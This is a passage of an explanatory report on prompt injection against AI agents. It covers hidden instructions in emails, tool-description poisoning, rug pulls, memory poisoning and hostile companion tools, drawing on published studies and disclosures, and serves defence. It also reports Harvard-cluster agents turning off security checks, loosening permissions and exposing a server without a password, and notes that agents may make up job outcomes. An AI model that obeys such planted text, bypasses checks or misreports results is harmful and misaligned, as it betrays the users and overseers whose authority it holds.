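# Prompt injection and tool-output manipulation against AI agents in laboratory and enterprise systems

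## What is prompt injection, and why can a model not simply ignore it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads text and writes text in reply. The attacker places words where the model will read them, and the model acts on them as if they came from the person it is working for. The attack matters most for AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Companies and laboratories now let agents send email, edit records, submit computing jobs and operate instruments. The agents choose their actions partly based on emails, web pages and files that outsiders can write.

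Suppose an office manager is organising a staff lunch and asks an agent to read the emails about it and summarise who is coming and what the caterer needs. Near the bottom of the caterer's email, somebody at the firm has added a line asking any AI assistant that reads it to double the order.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, and the user's request. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or setting a temperature. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the software carries it out, appends the tool response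 (the text or data that the tool returns) to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another call.

In the staff lunch example, the model receives the manager's request and requests a search of the mailbox. The software runs the search and adds four emails to the prompt, including the caterer's. The model then produces its next step from the whole prompt, which includes both the manager's request and the extra line in the caterer's email. It might open an attached menu or, if it has a tool for placing orders, double the lunch order.

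A model's context is everything it reads before its next step, and it mostly grows. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, as Bolin points out, so a line that came in with the second tool response is still there at the twentieth, unless the software has condensed the conversation. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to a person, and the caterer's line has a chance to take effect at every one of them.

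### One stream of text

The model receives the manager's request and the caterer's line in one sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for short pieces of text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, contrasts this with conventional programs, which have separate channels for different kinds of input. Security researchers generally trust what the developer and the user write and distrust tool responses, but an agent keeps all of it in a single context.

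Developers label each stretch of text with a role that signals how much weight it should carry. The system's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat tool responses as information rather than commands. But the labels are tokens in the same stream as the text they mark, and they only make some continuations more likely than others. Nothing inside a language model enforces them the way an operating system blocks a program from writing to a file without permission.

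Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how reliably role labels determine which role a model assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role label in turn and trained small classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then applied the classifiers to text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label. The classifiers mostly identified this text as the user's. They gave the tool role a probability of 20 percent or less, when it should have been close to 100 percent if the label alone determined the role.

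Attacks also succeeded more often when the measured confusion was higher. In a laboratory test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, they succeeded 2 percent of the time where confusion was lowest and 70 percent of the time where it was highest. Measuring this confusion requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders normally have only when a developer publishes the model's weights. For closed commercial models, the explanation is therefore an inference, though it fits the behaviour that outsiders can observe.

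### Why "ignore instructions in documents" does not work

Early on, people told models to disregard any instruction found in an email, but the models followed planted instructions anyway. Today's models are much better at resisting. Even more obedient models would not solve the deeper problem, though, because users often want the agent to follow instructions in documents.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user has asked for a summary, the request is part of the content to summarise. If the user has asked the agent to carry out what the document says, the same request is a legitimate command. Similarly, suppose a manager organising a staff lunch tells the agent to "sort out whatever the caterer needs", and the caterer emails to ask for a final headcount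 by Wednesday. The same email also contains a request to double the order, written in the same polite English. The agent should act only on the first request, because the manager would not have wanted the second, but neither sentence contains that information.

Knowing the sender only partly solves the problem. Chang and colleagues note that an instruction is not authorised just because it comes from a trusted source, and that an untrusted source may contain facts the task requires. An agent that ignored the caterer's email entirely could not be attacked through it, but could not use it to organise lunch either. This need for untrusted information also makes defences hard to judge. Wang and colleagues found that existing tests mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, which makes defences that suppress what the agent reads along the way look better than they are.

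### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of it. In these examples, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was told to translate a sentence that contained a different instruction, and it followed that instruction instead. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, explained that the problem mattered in practice because developers were building products by adding their customers' text to the end of their own instructions.

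In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions into the application to override what its developer told it. In the office, a staff member might message the lunch agent to try to cancel the developer's rule that large orders need the manager's approval.

Indirect prompt injection is an attack through content the agent reads while working for someone else. The attacker never touches the agent and may not even know it exists. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, and showed it working. They built mock applications with tools for search, email and note-keeping, and found that text planted in the content these applications read could steer the model. They also tested live products. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, could read the page open in a user's browser, so the researchers planted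 text in pages kept on their own machine and not published. Bing Chat filtered out certain requests when a user typed them but let them through when they appeared on a page. With GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, the effect was possible but fragile, and it was much weaker inside larger programs.

The planted text does not have to be visible to the agent's user. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an email with instructions in white lettering, which the recipient does not see but the agent reads like any other text. The planted text also does not have to contain an instruction. The doubled lunch is an example of instruction injection, in which the model treats hostile content as a command. An attacker could cause the same oversized delivery through data injection, by stating a false headcount as fact.

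### Three things it is easily mistaken for

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, but many people use the first term for any trick that makes a chatbot misbehave. Willison (2025) reasonably complains about this in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Developers who think the worst outcome is an embarrassing screenshot tend to decide that the problem belongs to the company that made the model. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, defines jailbreaking as getting a model to override its own safety behaviour and produce output that its makers meant it to withhold. An employee who coaxes the lunch agent into writing something vile about a colleague has jailbroken it. Doubling a lunch order is an ordinary action that breaks no safety rule, and it is wrong only because of who asked for it. The two can overlap, since an attacker may use a jailbreak to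 get at an agent's tools.

In an ordinary software intrusion, an attacker gains unauthorized access by stealing the manager's password or exploiting a bug in the ordering site. The caterer does neither. The agent logs in with its own credentials and places an order it has permission to place, so a check for stolen passwords or unpatched software would find nothing.

Agents also make mistakes when there is no attacker. The lunch agent might count one colleague twice because she replied twice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deletes files still in use because their names match the word "old". Screening emails for hostile text doesn't prevent these errors, but limiting what the agent may order or delete helps against both attacks and mistakes.

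### Does the database remedy carry over?

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. Programs use SQL to query and command databases. If a website builds an SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can enter a fragment of SQL in place of a surname and get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database then treats the text as a value, never as a command, whatever it contains.

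Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader soon pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already took the two separately, and that injections in the data slot still worked. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea" how to beat it reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post calling the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

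The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also once thought that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison had become dangerous. A parameterised query works because it enforces a distinction the database already makes between commands and values. A language model makes no such distinction and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Training a model to prefer instructions from the user, or marking the data sections more clearly, can make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither method gives the model an inherent distinction between instructions and data.

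The argument seems right about present models but is weaker as a prediction, and David C is careful to say only that prompt injection *may* never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Somebody could still design a model with separate channels for instructions and data, but the staff lunch would remain a problem. A website never needs to run a visitor's surname as a command, whereas an office agent needs to act on some of what the caterer writes. Strictly separating the channels would block the request for a headcount along with the request to double the order.

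### The confused deputy

David C instead compares prompt injection to a problem that computer security had named long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story, which he calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates other programs into machine code) let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the staff had given it permission to write files in its own directory, where the company kept its billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the company's billing records.

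The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. The compiler "serves two masters", as Hardy puts it, and had no way to keep their authority separate. The lunch agent is in the same position because it holds the manager's authority to spend money. If it follows the caterer's line, it uses that authority on behalf of the caterer, who has none.

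Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output must supply a capability for the file that will receive it, and can only supply one they hold. This works for a compiler because its code specifies which output it writes on whose behalf. A language model processes the manager's words and the caterer's together, and no code tracks which of them a given order for sandwiches came from. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what a confused one can do. One way is privilege separation, which prevents the part that reads untrusted content from taking consequential actions.

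### Why write access matters

Hardy also remarks that the compiler's code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler an extra permission. This applies almost unchanged to agents.

An agent that can only read and summarise the lunch emails can, at worst, produce a bad summary. If it reports an order for sixty in an office of thirty, the manager will probably notice. Write access is permission to change something outside the model, such as a record, a job queue or an instrument setting. An agent with write access that makes the same error orders sixty lunches. Syed and colleagues draw this contrast between chatbots and agents, noting that people can usually check and correct a false statement, while an action may be hard to reverse and the agent may repeat it before anybody looks. David C suggests planning for the worst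 case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Much of the early worry concerned stolen data. In *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, Willison (2025) concedes that his well-known warning about combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication covers only data theft. He prefers Meta's "Rule of Two", which also covers changes an agent can make. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the following in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm even when no private data is involved. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that any system that matters counts as sensitive, whether or not it is private.

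Under that interpretation, even the lunch agent has all three, since it reads a stranger's email, has access to the company's ordering account and can spend from it, so a person should approve the order. Only a few trays of sandwiches are at stake there, but if the agent had different tools, the same misreading could alter a supplier's record in a company database or start a machine in a laboratory.

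## What can AI agents change in laboratories, computing centres and companies?

What an agent can change depends on its tools and on the account it uses them with. *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (Kitchin, 2025) describes almost the smallest possible case, a teaching instrument at Carnegie Mellon University called Claude-Light (unrelated to Anthropic's Claude models). It consists of a coloured lamp and a light sensor that people can operate over the internet. An agent connected to it can do little more than set the lamp's red, green and blue levels and read the sensor, so an attacker could probably do little worse than change the light. Other agents use the same kind of tool call to move a robot arm, cancel a week-long computation or edit a customer's address.

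Developers used to write the link between each agent and each system by hand. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, along with ready-made connectors that people could install. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called a server connects the agent to a mailbox, a database or a machine and gives the agent a list of tools. Each tool has a tool description, which is free text explaining what the tool does and when to use it.

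### Laboratories

Automated laboratories are older than MCP, and their builders had to write their own connections. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, made 36 of 57 target materials in 17 days of unattended work. According to *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), A-Lab's software controls 28 devices of 16 types through adapters that programmers wrote by hand. Coscientist, an agent that used GPT-4, planned chemical reactions and ran them in a commercial laboratory that takes orders over the internet, but it had to work through the manufacturer's documentation for every new instrument.

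Two open standards already address part of this problem. In SiLA 2, an instrument's maker describes it as a set of features, each containing commands and properties, according to UniteLabs' *SiLA*. A property is a value that software can read, such as the serial number or current temperature in CETONI's *SiLA 2 Add-on*. A command makes the instrument do something. The descriptions specify the type of input each command expects, and instruments announce themselves on the local network so that programs can find them.

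The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) came out in January 2024, according to *OPC UA LADS*, a summary from SLAS, a professional society for laboratory automation. It extends OPC UA, a factory-automation communication standard, to laboratory equipment. The OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA* describes LADS's two views of a device, using a centrifuge as the example. The hardware view lists parts such as the lid, rotor and drive, with their maintenance records. The functional view covers what the machine does, including its sensors, controllers and the programs it can run. Software can upload a program, start it and collect the results. It can also read or write individual values.

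Software had write access to instruments well before agents did. Zhu and colleagues argue that both standards assume a program that knows in advance exactly which command to send. An agent starts from a goal in ordinary language and has to work out what the instrument can do. Zhu and colleagues have a reason to stress the gaps, because they are proposing their own protocol. SiLA 2 has also already been used to control instruments in an AI-managed search for laser materials across five laboratories from Toronto to Fukuoka. Their criticism still has merit, because a typed command specifies that a robot arm's speed must be a number but not that the arm is heavy.

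Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is an attempt to supply that kind of knowledge. Anthropic developed it with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre in the US, and opened it to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers as a research preview in August 2026. Its central piece is a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and a device. An MHS driver offers simple commands that read a value ("get temperature") or write one ("set temperature"). It also uses a standard format to let agents find each device on the network. This part of MHS resembles the properties and commands of SiLA 2.

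The bigger difference is that the driver also contains text for a model to read. The owner describes the machine in natural-language tags, including facts usually recorded in a paper manual or remembered by a technician. Owners can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. An agent new to the device learns to operate it from this file. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a manufacturer who limits the speeds and angles at which an agent may move a heavy robot arm.

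The agent can then control the device by calling tools through MCP, typing commands at a command line, or writing code that chains driver commands together. Code suits work that runs for hours or needs faster reactions than a model can manage, because the devices carry out the steps without waiting for the model. Anthropic describes Claude adjusting a laser, watching through a camera how the beam moved, and then writing a script that aligned the laser in one command. At QuEra, a quantum-computing company, an agent wrote a script that restores a laser's frequency. Hostile text in a tool response cannot redirect a finished script like these, because no model reads the text, but any error the agent wrote into the script will recur on every run.

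Several laboratories have let agents run real equipment this way. According to TNW, a scientist at the drug company Genentech sent Claude a PDF of an experiment, and the agent carried it out. At Janelia, Arco Bast used MHS to move a microscope across a sample of neurons and change its depth. "Running an experiment looks like asking Claude to start it," he says in Buntz (2026), *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a DNA-copying procedure and stops it at the right moment. Most of these accounts come from Anthropic and its partners, and they are good evidence of what the agents had access to but weaker evidence of how often things went wrong.

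*Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis of the pilots by the software company noze, recounts a failure that Genentech described. Genentech's agent was running a protein test with a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader when bubbles in a sample caused an error. The agent tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles, and staff had to tell it to move to a clean well. Each retry altered the sample, whereas a programmer can usually retry a failed command without making anything worse. Zhu and colleagues note that laboratory work uses up reagents and irreplaceable samples, and that some instruments can injure people or destroy equipment.

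MHS is not yet open source. Anthropic says it will release the standard after the preview, but had not done so by early December 2026. Two days after the launch, noze found no official code repository and no public specification, licence or written security model. Outsiders therefore cannot check how a driver enforces its limits, although a Carnegie Mellon pilot reportedly blocked six staged faults before any device moved.

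Laboratories can also connect agents without MHS. *NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) puts all the functions of an automated laboratory behind MCP servers. An agent can call those functions directly or turn a plain-language request into a workflow.

### Computing centres

Research computing centres run clusters, large groups of linked machines that many people share. To run a simulation, a user writes a batch script that names the program and states how many processors and how much memory and time it needs. Software called a scheduler queues these jobs and assigns them to machines. It ranks waiting jobs by factors such as how long they have waited and how much computing the research group has already used, starts each one when suitable machines are free, and stops any that exceed their time limit. Most research clusters use a scheduler called Slurm (*RASER*, 2026).

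Agents can now handle this whole routine. *ChatAtom* (2026) describes a system for simulating how atoms move. Its agent fills in a batch script from a template, copies the files to the cluster and submits the job through an MCP server. The system keeps the job number so the user can ask about progress later. In *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work* (2026), an agent turns a plain-language request into a job, submits it, checks its status and the start of its log, and fixes any wrong arguments. The experimenters allowed the agent ten attempts and required it to check the system at least twice, because it might otherwise make up the outcome.

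When a job fails, an agent can read the error log, edit the program and submit it again. Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026) tested this in *ASCEND* by planting a fault in a program, which the agent submitted, diagnosed, repaired and resubmitted. In another case, the agent reworked a 12,693-line geophysics program so that it ran in about two hours instead of twelve. It also exposed two bugs in the original, one of which had been silently changing the results. The researchers supervised the agent and did not keep transcripts of its sessions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the researchers did themselves.

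Agents like these are already heavy users of at least one large cluster. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, recorded activity on a Harvard cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. People running coding agents were 19.5 percent of the observed users but accounted for 55.8 percent of job submissions. The agents issued a median of 3.5 commands a minute, about twenty times the human rate. They cancelled 10.3 percent of their jobs, against 2.3 percent for humans, and usually submitted a new job soon afterwards. After a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request 3 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for humans.

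The Harvard agents also deleted many files and weakened security without an attacker's involvement. They issued one common forced-delete command about 101 times per user, compared with 18 for humans. Much of the deletion may have been tidying up after their own trial runs. But Zheng and colleagues also saw agents loosen file permissions, turn off security checks that stood in their way, and start a server that opened the cluster to the public internet without a password.

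The agents did all of this under the users' own accounts. With ASCEND, for example, the researcher logs in to the cluster once, with a password and a second confirmation, and the agent's commands reuse that connection for eight hours. The language model runs on a remote server and never holds the password, but the agent can still do anything the researcher's account allows. Liu and colleagues also supply an optional tool that checks job requests against the site's rules, but none of their four reported cases used it.

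*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes these inherited credentials as a general gap in how clusters work. The cluster checks who a user is and what belongs to them. An agent that starts from a valid login inherits the user's authority over files, tools and network connections, and the cluster does not keep checking whether the agent's actions still serve the user's task. The agent is like Hardy's compiler, except that it holds a person's entire account rather than one extra permission. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) analyses the threat of hostile text redirecting an agent into submitting a job the user never wanted. Such a job would pass the permission check.

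It might also be hard to tell afterwards who had submitted it, because agents and humans at Harvard share accounts. Zheng and colleagues had to trace which program had started which to identify the agents' commands. The agents were also reading text from outside the university. About 77 percent of their users had an agent that fetched something external, most often code or software packages.

### Companies

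An office agent typically gains write access one connector at a time. According to TNW, MCP links assistants to Gmail, Calendar and Slack. Other connectors cover ticket trackers, code repositories, databases and customer records. What the agent can change depends on the tools in each connector. An email connector may let it only search and read messages, or also send them. A database connector may allow only queries, or also let the agent alter and delete entries. An agent with full access to a support desk can answer a complaint and close the ticket. If it can also edit customer records, it can change the delivery address for a replacement.

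Programming agents such as Codex edit files, run tests and propose changes to code that a whole company relies on. Many projects now keep an AGENTS.md file with standing guidance for any agent that works on the code. Around 60,000 projects and agent frameworks use it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'*. Agents are supposed to follow the instructions in this file, and anybody with permission to edit the project can change them.

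Company agents also need accounts, and two arrangements are common. In one, an employee signs in and authorises the agent to act for them, which gives it some or all of their access, much as on a cluster. In the other, the agent has a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. An administrator can restrict a service account to only the permissions the agent's task requires, following the principle of least privilege.

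When many employees share one agent, its service account needs enough access to serve all of them. Unless the software also checks who is asking, a junior employee may be able to obtain salary records that they could not open directly. Companies rarely publish logs like Harvard's, so it is difficult to say how often they restrict these accounts properly.

Some changes that agents make in company systems are easy to reverse. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can undo a bad change, although the faulty program may already have run. An administrator can restore a customer record from a backup if somebody notices the error in time. But nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. Company agents also tend to read more text from strangers than agents in laboratories and computing centres do, because support agents handle messages from the public.

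| Setting | What a write changes | Can people undo it? | Who else can write text the agent reads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Instrument settings, robot movements, samples | They can reset most settings, but cannot recover a spoiled sample or used reagents | Authors of experimental protocols; whoever describes the device in its driver |
| Computing centre | Files, the job queue, use of shared machines | They can cancel or rerun a job, but the computing time is gone and deleted files need a backup | Authors of downloaded code and packages; colleagues with access to shared folders |
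| Company | Emails, tickets, code, databases, customer records | They can often restore code and records, but cannot take back a message somebody has read | Customers, suppliers and anyone else who can send an email or open a ticket; contributors to shared code |

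## How do hostile instructions reach an agent?

Hostile text can enter an agent's context through documents, emails and other messages, tool responses, tool descriptions, stored memory, and messages from other agents. These channels overlap because an agent usually opens a document by calling a tool, and text can move from one channel to another.

| Channel | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | How long the text lasts |
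|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and messages | Anyone who can send an email, open a ticket or edit a shared file | When a task leads the agent to open them | Until somebody deletes the document; each new session that opens it reads the text again |
| Tool responses | Whoever runs the tool, and anyone whose text the tool fetches | Right after the tool call | Usually until the session ends |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer, and anyone who gains control of its code or server | Before the first step and at every later one | As long as the tool stays connected |
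| Stored memory | The agent's memory software, working from whatever the agent has read | In later sessions, often before the first step | Until somebody deletes or replaces the entry |
| Messages from other agents | Any agent that can reach this one, and anyone who can influence that agent | When the other agent hands over a task | Until the task ends, though any changed records remain |

### Documents and messages

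Hostile instructions can reach an agent by email, as in the caterer example. A company's usual checks on incoming mail look for infected attachments and links to fake login pages, and a line asking for twice as many sandwiches contains neither. A person may also miss that line if it is at the bottom of a long email.

Attackers can also send hostile instructions in calendar invitations. A March blog post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers put hostile text in the description of a Google Calendar event. An agent that could read the calendar and run code on the user's computer could then leak private data. Someone reviewing only the calendar connector would have found little to worry about, because the damage depended on the agent also being able to run code.

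### Tool responses

A tool response may contain an email, search results, a status report, an error message or the log of a failed computing job. Agents need to act on much of this text. For example, the Model Context Protocol's rules, in *Tools* (2026), advise developers to pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its request and try again.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this channel in the laboratory by asking agents to list some notes and delete one. The tool that listed the notes was read-only, but the researchers had added to its response an instruction to delete a second note. They worded the instruction in four ways, including as an error message. Four of the five low-cost models tested together deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 215 of its 240 runs and Gemma 4 in only 10. The fifth model,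 DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never tried to. The results do not show how the most capable models would behave.

A reviewer could easily have approved the listing tool because it only reads. The deletion went through a second tool, which the agent needed for the user's own request.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, but a calendar server can't easily identify instructions that a stranger has written for an agent in an event description. Developers can also specify the format of a response, so that software can check that a temperature is a number and a note's title is text, but a hostile sentence passes this check because it is also text. MCP lets a response carry labels for its intended audience, priority and date of last change, but has no standard label for how far to trust it. In April 2026, the MCP group working on such labels still listed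 their use in tool responses as an open question (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Tool descriptions

A tool description works more like part of the model's instructions, though people tend to treat it as documentation. It is in the model's context before the agent takes its first step. The user often sees only the tool's name or a short summary.

*MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), from the agent security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for hostile text in a tool's description. The company's researchers built a hostile server and used it to demonstrate two attacks on Cursor, a widely used programming agent.

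In the first attack, the hostile server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions that the user would not normally see. When the agent used the tool, it read a settings file and a private login key from the user's computer and sent them to the server along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the call would have looked like a request to add two numbers.

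The second demonstration added a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The adding tool's hostile description included instructions for using the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the researchers' address, even when the user had specified a different recipient. The agent did not need to call the adding tool for this to happen. In the session log, the user would have seen only the trusted email tool, with the wrong address in the details of the call. Willison connected these findings to the confused deputy that month. The email tool worked correctly, but the agent used the user's authority over it for somebody else.

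Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full descriptions, putting stricter boundaries between servers, and checking descriptions for changes.

### Why one approval is not enough

Suppose the office manager connects the lunch agent to an online service that compares caterers' prices. The manager reads the service's description, finds nothing odd and approves the service. But the description is stored on the service's server, and the agent's software fetches it again when it refreshes its list of tools. If the service's developer rewrites the description next month, the agent will read the new version. In many clients (the applications that connect agents to servers), the manager's original approval also covers any later version.

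Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and compares it to an old problem with shared software packages, whose owners can publish a harmless version first and a harmful one later. The original developer may not be responsible for the harmful change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes cases where an attacker takes over a component the server depends on, or redirects the connection to a different server.

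Microsoft (2026) describes how this might happen in a finance department. A team gives its invoice agent access to an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. The person responsible for the service approves it without a separate security review. A later update changes the tool's description but not its name or summary. The next time an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the outside service. Each step looks normal because the tool is approved, the analyst has permission to see the invoices, and the company allows connections to that server.

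Microsoft reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026. It names no affected organisation, gives no count, and presents the finance case as a pattern rather than an account of one incident. The report therefore helps explain the weakness but is poor evidence of how common the attacks are.

Invariant Labs proposes pinning as a remedy. The client stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's description, and compares it with the hash of each new copy. If even one word changes, the hashes will not match, and the client can block the tool until somebody has reviewed it. Pinning doesn't help if the first version was already hostile, and it doesn't detect a server that keeps its description but changes what the tool does. It also creates review work, because honest developers update their descriptions too.

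### What has changed since April 2025?

The protocol still does not require pinning. A server's list of tools may change. Under the July 2026 rules, a server that supports change notices "should" send one to clients that have asked. The notice prompts the client to fetch the new list, but the tool rules do not require the client to show the user what changed or ask for approval again.

The July revision changed how clients obtain the list. Servers must now state how long a client can treat its copy as fresh, and they may not vary the list between connections, although it can still depend on the user's access permissions (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). These rules make an honest server's behaviour easier to predict, but the changelog includes no way to verify that a description is the one somebody approved. The maintainers plan the next release for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol,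 *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

The protocol also has annotations, which let a server label a tool as, for instance, read-only or destructive. They came out a few days before Invariant Labs published its findings, so they were not a response to that work. The server's developer writes the annotations, and a hostile developer can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they have reason to trust the server. The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in March 2026 that, in practice, most clients trust a server because the user installed it.

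Clients have been slow to add checks of their own. *MCP-38*, from March 2026, states that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. That may be too sweeping, because Microsoft warns only about configurations where a change does not trigger a new approval, which implies that others do ask for one. Yao and colleagues examined the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that support MCP. By default, 32 of them ran ordinary tool calls without any approval step. In 39, a server's warning that a tool was destructive made no difference. The survey covered approval of individual calls, not of changed descriptions, but a user who never sees the calls has one less chance to notice a problem.

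Microsoft advises companies to review a changed description as carefully as a change to the agent's own instructions. It also recommends its own products for inspecting descriptions and blocking sensitive data in outgoing calls.

### Interference between tools

In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues measured how easily one hostile tool can interfere with others. Between October 2024 and March 2025, they collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents, and got 66 of them running. They left out tools that needed a paid account or a complicated setup, such as an online shop.

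This was a laboratory test, and the researchers automated most of it. For each of the 66 target tools, their scanner generated two hostile companion tools, one to run before the target and one to run after it. Their descriptions offered plausible help with the target's work. The scanner then gave a test agent, normally running on GPT-4o, the target, one companion and five tasks that called for the target. If the agent ran a companion in at least one of the five tasks, the researchers counted the target as vulnerable.

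By this measure, 50 of the 66 tools were vulnerable, the study's headline figure of 75 percent. Companions also collected data connected with 48 of the tools and corrupted the inputs or results of 45. In one run, an agent that was supposed to look up Netflix's share price looked up Nike's instead.

For most of the vulnerable tools, the attack succeeded well above the low threshold of one try in five. The median success rate was five out of five for companions that ran first, and three or four out of five for those that ran second. A more important limit is that the 75 percent figure applies only after a developer has installed a hostile tool, and the study does not estimate how often that happens. Li and colleagues argue that the danger is realistic because developers often import tools in bundles and the public collections do little security vetting.

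The results also depend on the model. When Li and colleagues reran the LangChain attacks with companions that ran first, the success rate was 75 percent for GPT-4o and 26 percent for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. Llama 4 Scout often called tools in the wrong order or with invalid inputs, which broke the attack along with the task, so its lower rate does not necessarily mean it was more cautious. Li and colleagues suggest that better reasoning makes a model more susceptible, but they compared only three models, all now old. They also tried four existing defences on ten of the tools, and none consistently reduced the attacks.

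The developers of the 50 vulnerable tools could not have fixed the problem, because nothing was wrong with their tools. A tool might simply require its input in an unusual format, which lets an attacker present a hostile companion tool as help with the formatting. Companion tools are also hard to review. Some honest developers already write descriptions in capital letters ordering the model to always use their tool, so a pushy tone is weak evidence of an attack. Some toolkits also load their descriptions from a remote server when the agent starts, so a reviewer who reads only the installed code will not see the text given to the model.

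### Stored memory

Many agents save notes between sessions so that users do not have to repeat themselves. An attacker can plant text in these notes without access to them, because the memory software automatically saves material from emails and tool responses.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preferences about where to forward outgoing invoices. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the false preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

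Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems in the laboratory, using 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. They placed hostile text in one tool response per sequence and counted only what the agent did in later sessions. All five were susceptible, though some much more than others. Tailoring the text to each memory system raised attack success by about 2 to 31 percent.

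Someone checking an agent's memory might not recognise the attack. Memory software often summarises or rewrites what it stores, so the entry can keep the attacker's meaning without the original wording, and may look like an ordinary note about the user's preferences. If the agent acts on the entry, the software may also save a record of that session that repeats the attacker's instruction. Deleting the first entry will then leave the second in place.

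### Messages from other agents

Some companies give each agent a narrow job and let the agents pass work to one another. This can undo the benefit of limiting each agent's permissions, because an agent that can only read may be able to pass a task to one that can write.

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni disclosed an example involving Now Assist, the AI features in ServiceNow's software, which companies use to run help desks and handle internal requests. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, demonstrated the problem on the live product with agents and accounts he had set up. He put hostile text in a ticket using an account that could create tickets but could not read other people's.

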